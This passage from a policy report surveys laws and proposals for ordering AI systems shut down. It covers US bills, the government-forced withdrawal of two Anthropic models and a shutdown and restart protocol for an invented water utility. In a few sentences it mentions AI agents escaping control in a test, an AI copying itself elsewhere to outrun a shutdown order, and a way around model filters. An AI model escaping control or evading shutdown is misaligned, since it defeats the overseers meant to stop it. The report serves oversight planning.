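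These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

Even then, no public authority will be able to order anyone to use the Article 14 stop. The utility will have to judge the risk largely from the supplier's instructions. The supplier will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while the utility's water lasts 12 hours.

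**Asia.** South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no organisation to support it. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Vietnam divides the task more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

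**United States.** The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would apply to an AI system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and its developer offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The utility would fall well below these thresholds, but it could rent a model from a company that meets them.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to stop a model after certain incidents, including interference with a lawful shutdown, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Loss of control could include an AI disobeying its operator in critical infrastructure.

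The bill would give a city little protection from the shutdown itself. The company would have to tell its users about the order "to the extent practicable", but it would not have to do so before the order took effect. Only the company could ask for reconsideration. The request would not pause the order, and the answer could take five days, while the utility's tanks last half a day. The company would be unlikely to delay the shutdown while a city found its pump crews, because it could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

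The bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill therefore might not have covered the best-known recent case of AI agents escaping control.

Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Giella describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

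Feldgoise and colleagues include a Senate bill, S. 5417, among recent kill-switch proposals. In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). Senators had expected it to fail, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

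California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to strengthen independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Two years earlier, he had vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the officials who receive the reports any power to stop the AI. The United Kingdom had no binding AI law as of July 2026, according to Perez.

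### Why US officials cannot quickly cut a data centre's power

If an AI company refuses to act, officials might try to disconnect its data centre from the grid. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. US electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains. The rules also do not cover the possibility that software in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

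The realistic route is for a judge to order the data centre's operator to shut it down. The judge could eventually order the site disconnected, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere before either order takes effect. Forcing network companies to cut the site off instead would involve many private firms and legal powers that are unsuitable, untested or both.

In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore these obstacles. The gap matters more when an AI is breaking into hospitals and utilities but has not yet caused a disaster, because officials and grid companies would worry about acting unlawfully.

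The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government power to order a company to stop its model, but not to order an electricity company to disconnect a building, so it would not close this gap. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

The invented utility can cut the power to its own servers without asking a court. If it rented space in someone else's data centre, it would need a contract requiring the operator to switch off the utility's machines on request at any hour.

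### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already caused one large AI shutdown, without a law written for that purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

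Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, so American organisations that protect infrastructure also lost a security tool.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

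Both sides may have had a point. A weakness in a model that is good at finding software flaws could justify acting before anyone is hurt. But outsiders could not judge whether this one did, because the government kept its reasons private and the company, which wanted its product back, had most of the technical knowledge.

Restoring access was more orderly than stopping it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government checked the filter before access came back in stages, though no law required any of these steps.

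If the utility's AI had run on one of these models, 90 minutes' warning would have been enough to switch the pumps to their stored schedules but not to get crews to every station. For a reason unrelated to its water supply, the city would have had to manage without the AI for up to nineteen days.

### Should governments have a shutdown power?

Developers know the most about their systems, but they lose money when they switch them off, so they are poor judges of when to stop. A government can also coordinate companies that would otherwise act separately. Security firms and internet registries worked together voluntarily against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents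 a narrower case by Lieu and co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran, limited to the most powerful systems and the risk of catastrophe.

An official could abuse the power to order a shutdown by threatening to use it to punish a company or win a concession. Perez proposes that each emergency order identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary, and those affected would get a prompt review. These limits would make abuse harder to hide, although a court may still defer to the government when the government cites national security. The House bill provides for review but doesn't set an expiry date for orders or conditions for resuming.

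Officials can also make honest mistakes, and a mistaken shutdown could hurt people who depend on the AI. They could reduce this risk by asking the developer which essential services use the AI and giving those services a few hours' notice. In the utility's drill, eight crews needed four hours to take over. But notice gives a dangerous AI more time to act. It is suitable when the AI is unsafe to leave running for weeks, but not when it is already attacking someone.

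Attackers might also capture the power to order a shutdown. A single government computer that could switch off every large model would be an attractive target, but a legal power to order a stop does not require one. The government can send the order to people at the company, who check it by calling back on a known number and then use their own controls. This takes minutes longer but is much harder to exploit on a large scale.

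A public power to order a shutdown seems worth having as a backstop in case developers will not or cannot act, provided the law also limits how long an order lasts. It would be a poor first defence for a water utility, because officials in the capital will know less about the city's tanks than the night shift does and may be dealing with several emergencies at once.

### When the AI may return

None of the laws in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a stopped AI's return to service or what evidence they need, so the utility has to write its own conditions.

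**Staff have preserved the evidence.** The utility should keep the model's weights and operating data, the readings from its independent gauges, the commands each station received, and a note of who ordered the stop and why. Investigators should work on copies so that nobody alters the originals.

**Engineers have found and removed the cause.** A broken gauge needs replacing and testing. After a break-in, the utility has to close the route the attackers used, change its passwords and check every local controller. If the model was at fault, going back to an earlier version helps only if that version handles the same readings correctly.

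If nobody can find the cause, the utility could let the AI recommend settings while staff continue to control the pumps. Restarting the AI with full authority would be risky. Operators of the plant attacked with Triton restarted it without finding the cause of the first shutdown, and the plant shut down again.

**The AI has passed its tests.** It should first run in shadow mode. A week of five-minute cycles tests it 2,016 times. If none of the settings it proposes is dangerous, the rule of three supports an error rate below 3 ÷ 2,016, or about 0.15%. At 288 cycles a day, a rate near that limit would still produce a dangerous setting every two or three days. Engineers should therefore replay the incident itself as well, then return control to the AI one region at a time while crews remain on call.

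A named person should certify the restart before it begins. This person should not work for the AI's supplier or be responsible for the manual operation budget. The certificate should record the software version, the tests it passed and any remaining doubts. An impatient chief executive or mayor can ask the certifier for reasons but should not be able to order them to sign.

### An order of authority for the water utility

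The invented utility could put the following list on one page and keep a printed copy in the control room. The list leaves out the automatic surge protection because it operates without anyone's permission.

| Decision | Who may make it | Evidence needed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one station from the AI's control | Anyone working there | A reasonable fear of harm | Duty manager, within an hour |
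| Withdraw the AI's permission at every station | Duty manager, or the senior operator if the manager does not answer within five minutes | One credible warning if the crews passed their last drill, otherwise two independent ones | Operations director, within two hours |
| Switch off the AI's servers | Duty manager and on-call engineer, or either one if the AI is still reaching equipment | Engineers have copied the logs, or the AI still has access | Chief engineer, the next morning |
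| Erase the model | Chief executive and head of security together | Written findings, safe logs and an offline copy under another key | The board, beforehand |
| Return control to the AI | Chief engineer certifies, and the operations director agrees | All the restart conditions | An outside engineer, within a week |

Four rules would go below the table:

1. Nobody will face discipline for ordering a stop in good faith, even if nothing was wrong.
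2. Readings and reports that come through the AI are never enough, by themselves, to cancel a stop.
3. If an official or a supplier orders a stop, the duty manager withdraws the AI's permission first and then calls back on a printed number to check the order. A forged order will then do no more than put the pumps on their stored schedules.
4. Every role has a named deputy, and the control room calls all the numbers once a month, at night.
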